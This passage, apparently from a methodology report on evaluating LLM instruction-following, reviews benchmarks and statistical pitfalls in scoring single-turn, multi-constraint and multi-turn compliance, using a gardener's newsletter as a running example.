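Some of the largest reported effects of wording may be due more to the grader than to the model. Sadrieh recounts that an earlier study by Sclar and colleagues found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity in such studies comes from rigid scoring. Rewording a prompt can change the form of a model's answer without changing its substance, and the grader may not recognise a right answer in the new form.

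One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the usual scoring method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options instead of reading a written answer. By that method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When an LLM judge compared the model's written answer with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

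This is a strong reason not to take the older figures at face value, but it doesn't show that a program is a worse grader than an LLM judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that could recognise equivalent expressions, and accuracy was about as stable as under the LLM judge. A grader's reliability depends on whether it accepts every correct form of the answer.

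The human grading by Hua and colleagues also limits their conclusion. For each benchmark, they collected one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates and asked people to mark them. The marks were the same under every template for 73% of questions overall, which they count as evidence that templates have minimal effect on correctness. But correctness changed at least once for the other 27%, and rigid scoring can't explain that, because people did the marking. On MATH, where average accuracy was stable, correctness changed for 32% of the sampled questions. The samples are small, but they fit the finding by Faghih and colleagues that averages can hold steady while individual answers change.

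The objection has less force against IFEval++. A synonym can cause a grading error in a program that looks for a particular answer, but not in one that counts words. Grading programs can have other faults. For example, one original IFEval grader could count only the letters a to z, so it couldn't check a prompt that asked for the "#" character. Dong and colleagues repaired the faults they found and gave their validity checker the grading code so that it could catch others. GPT-5 passed all ten prompts in 78.4% of cases, so at most 21.6% of cases can contain a prompt that no model could pass.

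Averages and rankings are therefore much less sensitive to wording than early studies suggested, provided the scoring is sound. Individual results are still sensitive, and those are what a user sees. The gardener sends one version of her request and gets one reply, so it doesn't help her that another wording would have worked better or that someone else's request succeeded.

When an LLM judge replaces a rigid grading program, its verdicts can also depend on how the judging prompt is worded. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a small test in which two models judged pairs of replies under two judging prompts with the same meaning. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same reply under both prompts for eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini for seven. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, and choosing the better of two replies is harder than comparing an answer with a known solution, as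 the judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* did. But a semantic instruction such as "use a warm tone" has no known solution. A tester who uses a judge for it should keep the judging prompt fixed across all variants, then regrade a sample with a reworded judging prompt to see how many verdicts change.

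## Testing different kinds and numbers of instructions

A tester has to vary the kind of instruction and then the number, because rewording requests won't reveal that an assistant is bad at tables, or that it breaks a word limit when given seven other rules as well. The tester also has to report each kind separately, because a good average can hide one kind that usually fails.

### Six kinds of instruction

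For testing, it helps to sort instructions by what a grader must do to check them. The examples below come from the gardener's newsletter.

| Kind | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | "Keep every piece under 150 words" | A program counts the words |
| Layout | "Set out the planting calendar as a table" | A program finds the table, and a reader decides whether its columns make sense |
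| Required and forbidden words | "Say 'plot', never 'allotment'" | A program searches the text |
| Tone and audience | "Write for people who have never gardened" | A person or an LLM judge reads the piece |
| Conditional | "If a piece mentions money, end with the treasurer's email address" | The grader decides whether the condition applies, then checks the ending |
| One part only | "Write the opening paragraph in Spanish" | The grader isolates that paragraph, then checks its language |

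A conditional instruction needs test cases where the condition holds and cases where it doesn't. If only one newsletter piece in ten mentions money, an assistant that ignores the treasurer rule will pass 90% of the time. The tester should therefore report separately how often the address appears when it should and how often it appears when it shouldn't.

There is little published evidence on how well models follow conditional rules alone. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews earlier tests, including AgentIF, which uses system prompts and requests from real AI agents. The best model fully followed fewer than 30% of these. But AgentIF mixes conditional rules with rules about format, style and tools, so the figure doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the conditions.

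Each kind of instruction also needs enough test cases. With 50 replies per kind, a pass rate of 90% has a margin of error of about eight points, so a gap between 90% on length and 86% on layout could easily be due to chance.

### Familiar and unfamiliar constraints

IFEval, whose prompts IFEval++ builds on, tests only constraints that a program can check. Its 25 types include minimum word counts and required keywords, and each prompt has one to three constraints. IFEval is still an easy way to catch a badly broken model, but it no longer distinguishes between good ones. On LMMarketCap's leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 share first place at 93.5%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, has 92.3%. With 541 prompts, the sampling error on such scores is about two points either way. LLM Reference lists a top score of 96.8, and LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, is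 a tenth of a point behind.

A tiny model can score this well partly because developers train on constraints like IFEval's. Some of the few remaining failures come from flaws in the test, such as the contradictory prompts that Dong and colleagues repaired. Near-perfect scores don't mean that models have mastered even these 25 types of instruction, since GPT-5 scored much lower on IFEval++.

IFBench uses 58 types of constraint that IFEval lacks. Some would strike most users as odd, such as requiring all sentences to be the same length or forbidding consecutive words from starting with the same letter. Programs still check the responses. Liquid AI's *IFBench* documentation describes 300 prompts, five attempts at each, and "loose" scoring, which forgives superficial problems such as an introductory line before the answer.

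In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), the research institute that built IFBench, published scores showing that the benchmark still separated leading models. Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, and three Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. One of these, Claude Opus 4.7, was only three points behind GPT-5.5 on a broad index of ability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, says that complex instruction-following overlaps little with the coding and tool use that most labs train for. His explanation fits the way scores cluster by developer. But a low score on strange constraints doesn't show that a model will fail at ordinary ones, so a buyer who needs tables and word limits should test those.

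AdvancedIF covers tone and audience, which the previous two tests do not, by using written criteria instead of programs to check replies. According to Kutomanov, experts wrote 1,645 dialogues, each with up to 20 criteria, covering complex single requests, requirements that carry over many turns, and rules in a system prompt. An LLM judge checks the reply against each criterion, and the reply passes only if it meets them all. GPT-5 with reasoning passed 77.9%. Written criteria can express almost any instruction, but the judge's errors make the score less reliable.

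### Tying constraints to parts of a document

IFEval and IFBench check each constraint against the whole reply, so they can't properly test a request such as the Spanish opening paragraph. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for such requests. The model receives a topic and usually an outline, with constraints listed under particular headings. In one task, it must write a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, with a history section that is in German, uses the word "tournament" at least three times and explains how the championships began.

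Software then splits the reply at its headings and checks each constraint against its own section, so a model gets no credit for writing German in the wrong section. Programs check the outline, language, word counts, capitalisation and emoji, and an LLM judge checks the content, lists, tables and code. The score is a weighted average of the constraints met, with the outline worth 10%. A model can therefore score 96% and still make a mistake in many of its documents. The team tested 17 models on 784 tasks, with eight replies to each task.

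All the frontier models scored close to the maximum on following the outline, counting emoji and covering the required content. They differed most on lists, tables, code and capitalisation. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, averaged 96% and 95% on tasks with an outline. But on code samples Kimi K3 scored 98%, while the other three frontier models, including GPT-5.5, scored between 73% and 83%, so the average would be a poor guide for someone choosing a model to write software documentation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other mid-range models fell behind mainly on lists and tables. GPT-5 nano, a small model, scored lower than the frontier models on every type of instruction, with the largest gaps on tables and capitalisation.

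Some tasks had no outline and applied every constraint to the whole document. Most strong models did much worse on these tasks, even though the tasks had far fewer constraints.

| Model | Constraints tied to sections | Constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90 | 72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88 | 65 |
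| GPT-5 nano | 59 | 71 |

Goldstein and colleagues conclude that constraints on a whole document are the hardest kind. The number of constraints can't explain this result, because the gap remained for all but one of the models compared on tasks with ten constraints or fewer. But the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways. Prompts with an outline list their constraints as bullets, while the others run them together in prose. The team also didn't check whether each task's constraints conflict, which seems more likely when every constraint covers the same text. For example, a document can't easily be all in capitals and contain working Python code. GPT-5 nano's tie with GPT-5.5 is another reason to suspect that some of these tasks have no fully correct answer.

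The outlined tasks also show that adding rules to one section of a document can make a model worse at following the rules in another. The team held the number of constraints on a section fixed and added more elsewhere in the document, in three steps. Each step lowered the section's score by 0.4% for Kimi K3, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano. A weak model may therefore follow a rule reliably in a short test but break it in a long document with many other rules.

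### How many instructions a model can follow

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduces IFScale, the best-known test of how models handle increasing numbers of instructions. Each prompt asks for a business report that includes every word on a list of 10 to 500 words, and a program counts how many appear. When the list had 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them.

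Performance declined in three patterns as the number of keywords grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, both reasoning models, were nearly perfect up to about 150 keywords and then declined. GPT-4.1 declined steadily. Weaker models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped sharply early and then levelled off at between 7% and 15%. When there were many keywords, most failures were omissions, not near misses such as "accountable" for "accountability". Models were most likely to favour keywords near the start of the list at around 150 to 200 keywords, so a tester should shuffle the order. The score also doesn't measure damage to the report. At 500 keywords, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword, and its reports became less coherent.

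Newer models do far better on this task. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) describes a rerun in which current models included all 500 words, so the testers had to extend the list. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words when the list reached 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at about 750 and missed nearly half of a 2,000-word list. Some failures were new, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes using its whole output allowance on reasoning and producing little or no report. Arize sells software for monitoring AI systems, but it released its code and data, and its results for three of the original models roughly matched the 2025 figures. The improvement is too large to come from small differences in method.

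A model that can include 2,000 specified words in a reply may not be able to follow 2,000 instructions of other kinds. Arize suggests that very long instruction files are now practical, but acknowledges that keywords are only a proxy for other instructions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on between 10 and 160 rules at once. The rules mixed word counts, paragraph counts, required and forbidden words, and exact opening and closing text. With 80 or more rules, no model produced a reply that met them all, whether the rules were in prose, bullets or a table, and whether they were in the system prompt or the user's message.

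These results don't contradict Arize's, because a perfect reply is a much stricter standard than a high share of keywords. A model that met each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, would meet all 80 less than 2% of the time. But the results do show that a high keyword score is weak evidence that a model will follow a long and varied set of rules.

Keyword instructions are also unusually easy to combine with others. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, August 2026) tested 15 models on 36 types of constraint, with one to twelve in each prompt and programs checking them all. Models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, and 90% of the time across the whole test. Their success rate at writing an exact number of paragraphs fell from nearly 100% to 40%. With each added constraint, constraints on structure lost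 about twice as much of their original pass rate as constraints on words did. Vasileva found that the most fragile constraints were generally those a model must keep track of throughout the reply, such as a count. Extra rules are therefore likely to affect the gardener's word limit more than her ban on the word "allotment".

The number of rules a model can follow also depends on how much work each rule creates. Kutomanov tested GPT-4o mini, an older small model, on rules that each replaced one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 rules before its accuracy fell below 95%, but only about 18 when every word in the text needed replacing. A limit on the number of instructions therefore applies only to tasks like the one used to measure it.

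### When every constraint has to hold

A user who sets six rules usually wants all six followed. The measure for this is the joint pass rate, the share of replies that satisfy every constraint at once. If failures are independent, it is the product of the individual pass rates:

joint pass rate = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If an assistant meets each of six constraints 95% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all six in about 74% of replies (0.95⁶). An assistant that seems reliable on each constraint will therefore break at least one in about a quarter of its replies. To meet all six 95% of the time, it would have to meet each one about 99.1% of the time.

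If failures aren't independent, the joint rate can be anywhere from 70% to 95%. It is 95% if all the failures occur in the same replies, and 70% if no reply has more than one failure, because the six 5% failure rates then add up to 30%. These limits assume that the tester measured each rate with all six constraints in the prompt. They may not hold for rates from separate single-constraint tests, because two instructions that are each easy alone may be impossible together.

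Replies tend to fail two constraints together when both depend on the same feature of the reply. Vasileva measured this with φ, a correlation between pass/fail outcomes that is zero when they are unrelated. φ averaged only 0.067 across 601 pairs of constraints, so independence was usually a good approximation. But it was 0.50 for an exact sentence count and an acrostic (a text whose sentences' first letters spell a word), because a reply with too few sentences fails both.

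A reply that the model never finishes can fail every constraint. DeepSeek V4 Pro met 22.4% of Vasileva's constraints and met all the constraints in 22.4% of replies, which suggests that its replies tended to succeed or fail as a whole. The output limit was part of the problem. With a higher limit, the share of replies that met every constraint fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three. Testers should count unfinished replies separately, because a higher output limit may be enough to fix them.

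Conflicts between instructions lower the share of replies that follow all of them. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave GPT-5-mini eight instructions, including one to answer in JSON, a strict data format. The model answered in JSON but broke four of the other instructions, including one that required a Markdown heading. Of all 231 pairs of instructions, 15 were logically impossible, and about 12% of the rest failed together more often than their separate pass rates predicted. The exact share is doubtful because the paper's 95% interval, 4.6% to 11.6%, excludes its own estimate. Some compatible instructions also conflicted in practice. For example, one instruction required exactly five bullets and another required a section headed "Assumptions", and no reply did both.

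Vasileva, by contrast, found almost no pairs that interfered with each other. The two studies differ partly because Vasileva removed incompatible combinations before testing, while Anand and Chattaraj chose theirs at random. This matters more as the number of constraints grows. At twelve constraints, Vasileva's software rejected about 98% of random combinations. Anand and Chattaraj report that the share of instructions followed fell from about 96% with one instruction to between 20% and 60% with twenty, depending on the model. Part of that fall must come from requests that no model could satisfy. Testers should remove such combinations when measuring a model's ability, but if they appear in a deployed system prompt, the company should fix the prompt.

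Vasileva found low joint rates even when the constraints were compatible. The rate fell below 50% at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, at six for Claude Opus 4.7, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. These figures underestimate performance in ordinary use because the test includes puzzles, such as writing a sentence that correctly reports its own word count. The gardener's rules are easier, so an assistant should be able to follow more of them at once.

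The product formula also fails when applied to an average over different models. Suppose one model meets each of six constraints 95% of the time and another meets each 45% of the time. Their average is 70%, and 0.70⁶ is about 12%, but the true average of their joint rates is about 37%, nearly all of it from the stronger model. Averaging over easy and hard requests causes the same problem. Such averaging probably explains much of the discrepancy in Vasileva's pooled results. With eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time, which would imply a joint rate below 0.1%, but they met all eight in 5.7% of replies. The safest approach is to count the replies that meet every constraint and use the formula only to plan a test or look for signs of conflict.

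### Scoring by program or by LLM judge

If a short program can check whether a reply meets a constraint, testers should use one, because LLM judges are bad at such checks. Kutomanov recounts a study by Harada and colleagues that gave models ten IFEval-style instructions at once. The pass rate was 65.7% according to an LLM judge, but 21.3% when a program did the checking.

Programs make a different kind of mistake, accepting any reply that meets the letter of a rule. Vasileva found that 82.4% of the replies that passed a requirement for code blocks did so with empty ones. A program that checks for a table would accept a planting calendar with no plants in it. Pairing the layout check with a criterion about content fixes this, but assessing the content usually requires a judge.

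Tone, audience and most questions of content also need a judge, and the main danger is that it will miss failures. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with careful human labels on 6,011 replies to 842 instructions. It scored each judge with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when the judge finds most cases of a given kind and raises few false alarms. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.91 at recognising constraints that a reply met but 0.68 at recognising violations. People who hadn't helped to build the test scored 0.92 and 0.74. Qwen3-32B, an open model, scored 0.85 and 0.34. A judge that approved everything would also have scored about 0.85 at recognising met constraints, because people had marked about three-quarters of all constraints as met.

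Judges were most accurate when checking numbers and format, which a program could often check instead, and least accurate when judging style and whether a reply suited the situation. They also did worse when instructions contained more constraints and when the replies came from stronger models, so errors are most likely in the tests that matter most for a good assistant.

*SEQUOR* (2026) found the opposite pattern, with all four candidate judges better at detecting violations than at confirming that a reply met its constraint. The difference probably comes from the test replies. *SEQUOR* used replies from models told to break a constraint on purpose, which tends to produce obvious violations. Wen and colleagues used replies from models that were trying to comply, which is closer to what a tester faces. In that setting, a judge that catches a rude thank-you note may still miss one that is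 only a little cold.

High agreement with people can hide a judge's leniency. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.82 between human experts and GPT-4o-mini, which judged semantic and legal constraints. If most replies comply, a lenient judge can agree with people most of the time and still miss many of the failures. Testers should therefore also report how often the judge accepts bad replies.

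The text given to the judge matters as much as the choice of model. Goldstein and colleagues had people label 305 pairs of a constraint and a reply, 78 of them failures. When their judge, Gemma 4 31B, was given the whole request and the whole document, it approved 292 of the 305. When it was given only the relevant passage and a short description of its purpose, it rejected 33 of the 78 failures instead of 10, but still accepted the other 45 (58%). The high scores for content in *LIFT* may therefore be too generous, as may some of the scores for lists, tables and code.

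Wen and colleagues' results support asking a judge about one constraint at a time. Most of the judges they tested both ways ranked replies more accurately with a checklist than by comparing whole replies. Letting the judge reason before answering also helped, as did taking the majority of several verdicts, though using more than about seven verdicts added no further benefit.

A tester can also correct for a judge's known errors. Let h be the share of good replies that the judge accepts and f the share of bad replies that it accepts. Then:

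true pass rate = (reported pass rate − f) ÷ (h − f)

In Goldstein and colleagues' sample, h was 0.97 and f was 0.58. If a judge with those error rates reported that 90% of newsletter pieces had a warm tone, the true figure would be about 81%. The tester should estimate both rates for each kind of instruction, because a judge may be strict about tone and lenient about audience. To estimate f, people need to label many failures, and a strong assistant produces few. The tester can add more by writing bad replies on purpose, but these should be subtly wrong, because obvious failures are easier to catch and would make f look too low.

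## Testing whether instructions hold over many turns

An assistant may follow all three of the gardener's rules in its first reply and break one in its thirtieth. To check for this, a tester gives a standing instruction once, continues the conversation without repeating or changing the instruction, and checks whether later replies still comply. The result depends heavily on which replies the tester scores and on who wrote the earlier ones.

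### Last replies and unbroken records

Suppose an assistant has a 98% chance of keeping the ban on bullet points at each turn, whatever happened at the other turns. Its chance of getting through n turns without a failure is:

P(no failure in n turns) = 0.98ⁿ

If an assistant has a 98% chance of following a rule at each turn, and failures are independent, it would follow the rule throughout 82% of 10-turn conversations and 36% of 50-turn conversations. With three such rules, fewer than 5% of 50-turn conversations would have no failures. To follow even one rule throughout 90% of 50-turn conversations, the assistant would need a 99.8% chance of following it at each turn.

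A tester who scores only the last reply won't notice the problem, because that reply passes 98% of the time whether it is the tenth or the fiftieth. Another assistant might have the same 2% chance of a first failure at each turn, but keep using bullet points in every reply after its first failure. The table compares the two over 50 turns.

| Score | Assistant with isolated slips | Assistant that never recovers |
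|---|---|---|
| Last reply complies | 98% | 36% |
| Average over all 50 replies | 98% | 62% |
| Conversation has no failures | 36% | 36% |

Scoring only the last reply identifies the assistant that never recovers, but it makes the other look nearly perfect. Counting the conversations in which the instruction was never broken makes the two look identical, though the gardener would much prefer the assistant that slips occasionally. A tester who scores every reply can calculate all three figures.

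Grading errors distort the count of unbroken conversations most. GPT-oss-120B, the judge model in *SEQUOR*, wrongly rejected 11.5% of compliant replies in a validation test. At that rate, if errors were independent, a flawless assistant would pass all ten turns of a conversation only 29% of the time. The count therefore suits rules that a program can check, such as the ban on bullet points, while the average over all replies is safer for a rule like keeping a warm tone.

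A single conversation without a failure is also weak evidence that an assistant follows a rule reliably. An assistant that breaks the rule on 5% of turns will still get through 50 turns without a failure in about one conversation in 13.

### Tests that score only the last reply

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 273 conversations of up to ten turns, and each model writes only the final reply. In 69 of them, the user gives a standing instruction in the first message. For example, a user planning a children's film festival asks the assistant never to recommend films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18. The other conversations test whether the model uses facts the user mentioned earlier, edits the right version of a document, and stays consistent with the assistant's earlier statements.

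For each conversation, a person wrote a yes/no question that a judge could answer from the final reply alone. Judges agreed with human raters about 94% of the time when given this question, but only about 37% of the time when given the whole conversation and general criteria instead.

In January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest among frontier models, at 41.4%, while GPT-4o scored 12.5%. On the standing instructions alone, they scored 58.6% and 14.3%. These figures overstate how often the models failed in ordinary use, because the team kept only conversations in which at least three of six frontier models failed.

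Scores have since roughly doubled. GPT-6.1 Sol now leads the leaderboard run by Scale Labs, part of the company that built the test, with 82.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 78.7%. The old and new scores aren't strictly comparable, because the company changed the judge model and revised 54 conversations in early 2026. Gupta and Siegel (2026) report in *MultiChallenge Update* that models had by then improved most at keeping standing instructions and using earlier facts. Editing the right version of a document remained hardest, with an average score of about 38.5%. The headline score averages all four skills, so the score for standing instructions is more useful to a buyer who mainly needs those to hold.

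*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer, harder test that separates format constraints from semantic instructions. The researchers took topics from existing requests and had a language model plan the user's side of a conversation. For the format tasks, they worked one to three constraints from IFBench into the user's messages, always putting the first in the opening message. A strong model, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, then wrote the assistant's side and made up to eight attempts at the final reply. The researchers kept a task only if at least one attempt met every constraint.

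This produced 1,245 format tasks of four to ten turns each and 1,471 semantic tasks of up to ten turns, typically with six criteria. Each tested model received the conversation with the earlier replies filled in and wrote only the last one. That reply passed only if it met every constraint or criterion. The table gives the joint pass rates of six of the 14 models.

| Model | Format constraints | Semantic instructions |
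|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.2 | 70.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 18.2 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.9 | 55.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the format tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 on the semantic ones, although the two rankings were broadly similar. Claude's lead may be partly due to how the test was built, because Claude wrote the semantic tasks and the team kept only those Claude could pass.

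The low format scores come mostly from the difficulty of the constraints rather than from forgetting. On average, models met only 37.5% of individual constraints, many of which require exact control of wording. In one task, the last word of each sentence had to be the first word of the next, and Claude Opus 4.6 failed because it ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light". Tasks with a single constraint had an average joint pass rate of 33.4%. The rate was 20.5% when there were two constraints and 12.5% when there were three, while the pass rate for individual constraints stayed roughly flat.

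Reasoning before the reply raised Qwen3.5 27B's score on format tasks from 22.3% to 37.6%, though its replies grew from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. This complicates comparisons in the main results, where the commercial models reasoned and most of the open ones did not. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B would have beaten Claude Opus 4.6 on format. But reasoning doesn't always help. On Scale Labs' earlier *MultiChallenge* leaderboard, GPT-5.1 scored 63.4% with reasoning and 51.2% without, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37.2% at its highest reasoning setting and 56.0% without reasoning.

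For the semantic tasks, Xu and colleagues had three judge models grade the same replies. A model's score varied by 5 to 9 points depending on the judge. GPT-5.5 was the strictest judge for 13 of the 14 models, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient for 12. The judges ranked the models almost identically, so such scores are useful for comparing models under one judge but are weak evidence of the absolute failure rate.

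### Roles and rules in a system prompt

A company that sets its assistant's role or tone in the system prompt needs the assistant to maintain it for the whole conversation. *SysBench* (Qin, Zhang et al., 2024) tested this with 500 system prompts, each followed by five user messages. About a fifth of the messages conflicted with the system prompt. GPT-4o checked the replies against checklists written by people, and its verdicts matched human ones more than 94% of the time.

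The team reported three scores, each stricter than the one before. When tested, GPT-4o met 87.1% of constraints and satisfied every relevant constraint in 76.4% of replies. The strictest score is the average share of a conversation that a model completes before its first failure, and GPT-4o got 54.4%. A model that first fails at turn 4 of 5 scores 60% for that conversation, even if its fifth reply is perfect.

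If GPT-4o had passed each turn independently 76.4% of the time, it would have scored about 48% on this last measure. Its higher score suggests that failures cluster in certain conversations, tend to come late, or both. Weaker models did much worse, with Llama 3.1 8B scoring 24.9%. All of these models date from 2024, and five turns are too few to show whether models gradually stop keeping to a role over a long conversation.

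On the same test, the *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024) found that models generally kept to a role or a format more easily than to a style or to rules about what actions to take. A model can also keep a role's tone but ignore the limits on what the role knows. In a ComplexIF task, the system prompt describes Pixel, a playful social media strategist whose knowledge ends in early 2023 and who should admit this if asked about later trends. At turn 5, the user asks what is popular in June 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the lively tone and included an emoji, but presented its advice as current.

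A tester should therefore split a role into separate entries, as with any other set of instructions, and include messages likely to make the assistant break each one. If every message to Pixel is about hashtags, a 50-turn test could miss that it ignores the limit on its knowledge.

### Tests that score every reply

*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2026) runs each conversation until a simulated user loses patience, which happens after three failed replies in a row. One good reply fully restores the user's patience. The paper's benchmark, EvolIF, has 150 conversations in which the user also switches topics and revises constraints, so it tests more than whether an assistant keeps following the same instructions.

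GPT-5 did best, with a stability of 66.40%. Stability is the share of fully compliant replies in each conversation, averaged over conversations. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.81%, and Mistral Large 3 scored lowest of the ten models, at 38.56%. GPT-5's conversations lasted 19.3 turns on average and included 14.1 fully compliant replies, but its longest run without a failure averaged only 8.8 turns.

GPT-5's failures tended to cluster. Across all conversations, 72.9% of its replies passed. If each reply had passed independently at that rate, three failures in a row would have taken about 68 turns to occur on average, not 19. After a failure, GPT-5 got the next reply right only 29% of the time, though the stopping rule lowers this figure somewhat because every conversation it stops ends in consecutive failures. The model may have been copying its own mistakes. A simpler possible explanation is that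 a constraint the model can't meet stays in force until the user changes it, so the model fails it again at each turn.

The patience limit is arbitrary, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, and it affects the results. They repeated the analysis with other limits, scoring each model by adding up the share of constraints it met at each turn. GPT-5 led Llama 4 Maverick by 5.0 points when the user left after one failure, and by 11.9 points with a limit of three.

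A test that ends a conversation early when the model does badly is also a poor way to measure decline. The conversations still running at turn 30 are those in which the model has done well, so its average accuracy at that point will look too high.

*SEQUOR* avoids this problem by running every conversation for 50 turns, whatever the model does. The team extracted rules from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and removed those that models tend to follow unprompted. In the simplest version, the user gives one rule in the first message and then asks 49 more questions, none of which depends on an earlier answer. In another version, the user starts with three compatible rules, and a reply passes only if it follows all three. The table shows the drop in accuracy from the first turn to the last, in percentage points.

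| Model | One rule | Three rules |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4.5 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 10.5 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.5 | 28.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0 | 44.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 35.5 | 41.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40.0 | 54.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.5 | 62.0 |
| Average of all 11 models | 26.1 | 37.5 |

Size alone doesn't explain which models decline, since Qwen3 4B declined much less than Gemma 3 27B. If accuracy on one rule fell from 90% to 64%, the joint pass rate for three independent rules would fall by 47 points. That is more than the average fall in the test, so the larger fall with three rules doesn't mean that accuracy on each rule falls faster.

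Some of the decline may have occurred because the software cut the oldest text, including the only statement of the rule, when a conversation grew too long for a model's context. This was especially likely for GPT-oss-120B, whose one-rule conversations averaged 95,000 tokens. But its accuracy still fell by 41 points in a version where the user kept changing the rules, so that every active rule was at most 15 turns old. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which can read more than a million tokens, also declined.

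### Whether longer conversations are harder

Xu and colleagues found no sign that models follow instructions less often as a conversation gets longer. Between four and ten turns, the pass rate on format tasks rose by 0.53 points per extra turn, with a standard error of 0.46, which is consistent with no effect. Models followed constraints from the opening message as often as those stated just before the final reply. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues also saw no trend in conversations of up to ten turns. The large declines in *SEQUOR* seem to contradict both results.

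The number of constraints can't explain the disagreement. Accuracy fell by 26 points in *SEQUOR* with only one constraint, while length had no detectable effect in ComplexIF with one, two or three. The choice of models can't fully explain it either, since both studies tested GPT-OSS 120B.

Xu and colleagues suggest that results may differ in much longer conversations, and their own data don't rule this out. If the average one-rule decline in *SEQUOR* were spread evenly, it would be about half a point per turn. The 95% interval for ComplexIF runs from a loss of about 0.4 points per turn to a gain of 1.4, so it only just excludes a decline that fast. It doesn't exclude Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's average decline of 0.2 points per turn.

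The design of ComplexIF could also hide a decline. If extra turns made some tasks too hard for the strong model that built the test, the team would have discarded those tasks. And 36% of the tasks that the team analysed individually were solved by none of the 14 models, so the scores had less room to fall.

Still, models can become much less accurate at following a rule in under ten turns. In one version of *SEQUOR*, the user replaced the rule every ten turns, and average accuracy returned to about its opening level each time, including at turn 41. By turn 50, it had fallen to about 23 points below that level. Models in ComplexIF still followed rules just as old well, so a rule's age can't be the only thing that affects accuracy.

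ComplexIF and *SEQUOR* also differ in who wrote the earlier replies. ComplexIF gives every model the same replies, written by a strong model, so a weak model reads mostly good examples of how to respond. In *SEQUOR* each model reads its own replies, so if it uses a banned pronoun once, it may copy that mistake later. Jia and colleagues similarly object that fixed conversations can't capture how a model's own replies shape what follows.

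This explanation fits the low recovery rates in EvolIF and probably accounts for part of the disagreement. But no one has shown this directly, because the studies with fixed replies were also the ones with short conversations. Other causes, such as a model paying less attention to distant text, would produce a similar decline.

Even a short conversation may make models worse at following instructions. Xu and colleagues ran seven open models on IFBench's standalone prompts, and all seven did worse on ComplexIF, even on tasks with a single constraint. Gemma 4 31B passed 51.0% of the IFBench prompts and 38.6% of the single-constraint tasks. The two benchmarks use different mixes of constraints, so the gap isn't a clean measure of the effect of conversation. But it is consistent with what Graf and colleagues found earlier, that models often handle a request less well when other turns come before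 it. Perhaps performance drops in the first few turns, changes little in the next few, and declines again over dozens.

A tester can separate the effect of conversation length from the effect of the assistant's own earlier replies by running the same user messages twice. In the first run, the assistant writes every reply. In the second, the tester supplies compliant replies except at turns 5, 10, 25 and 50, where the assistant writes its own. The tester scores each of these, then replaces it with a compliant one before continuing. A decline in both runs would point to length. If only the first run declines, that would point to the assistant's own mistakes, and the company running the newsletter tool could help by correcting a bad reply before it becomes part of the context.

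## Testing requests given a piece at a time

The tests so far state each instruction in full, but users often don't. The gardener might ask for a notice about the next work day, give the date in her second message, mention gloves in her third, and say in her fourth that the notice has to fit on a postcard. The assistant then has everything it needs, so its notice should be as good as if she had said it all at once.

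A tester can check this with a sharded request, a complete request split into pieces that the user reveals one per turn. The tester can also run the complete request and compare the scores.

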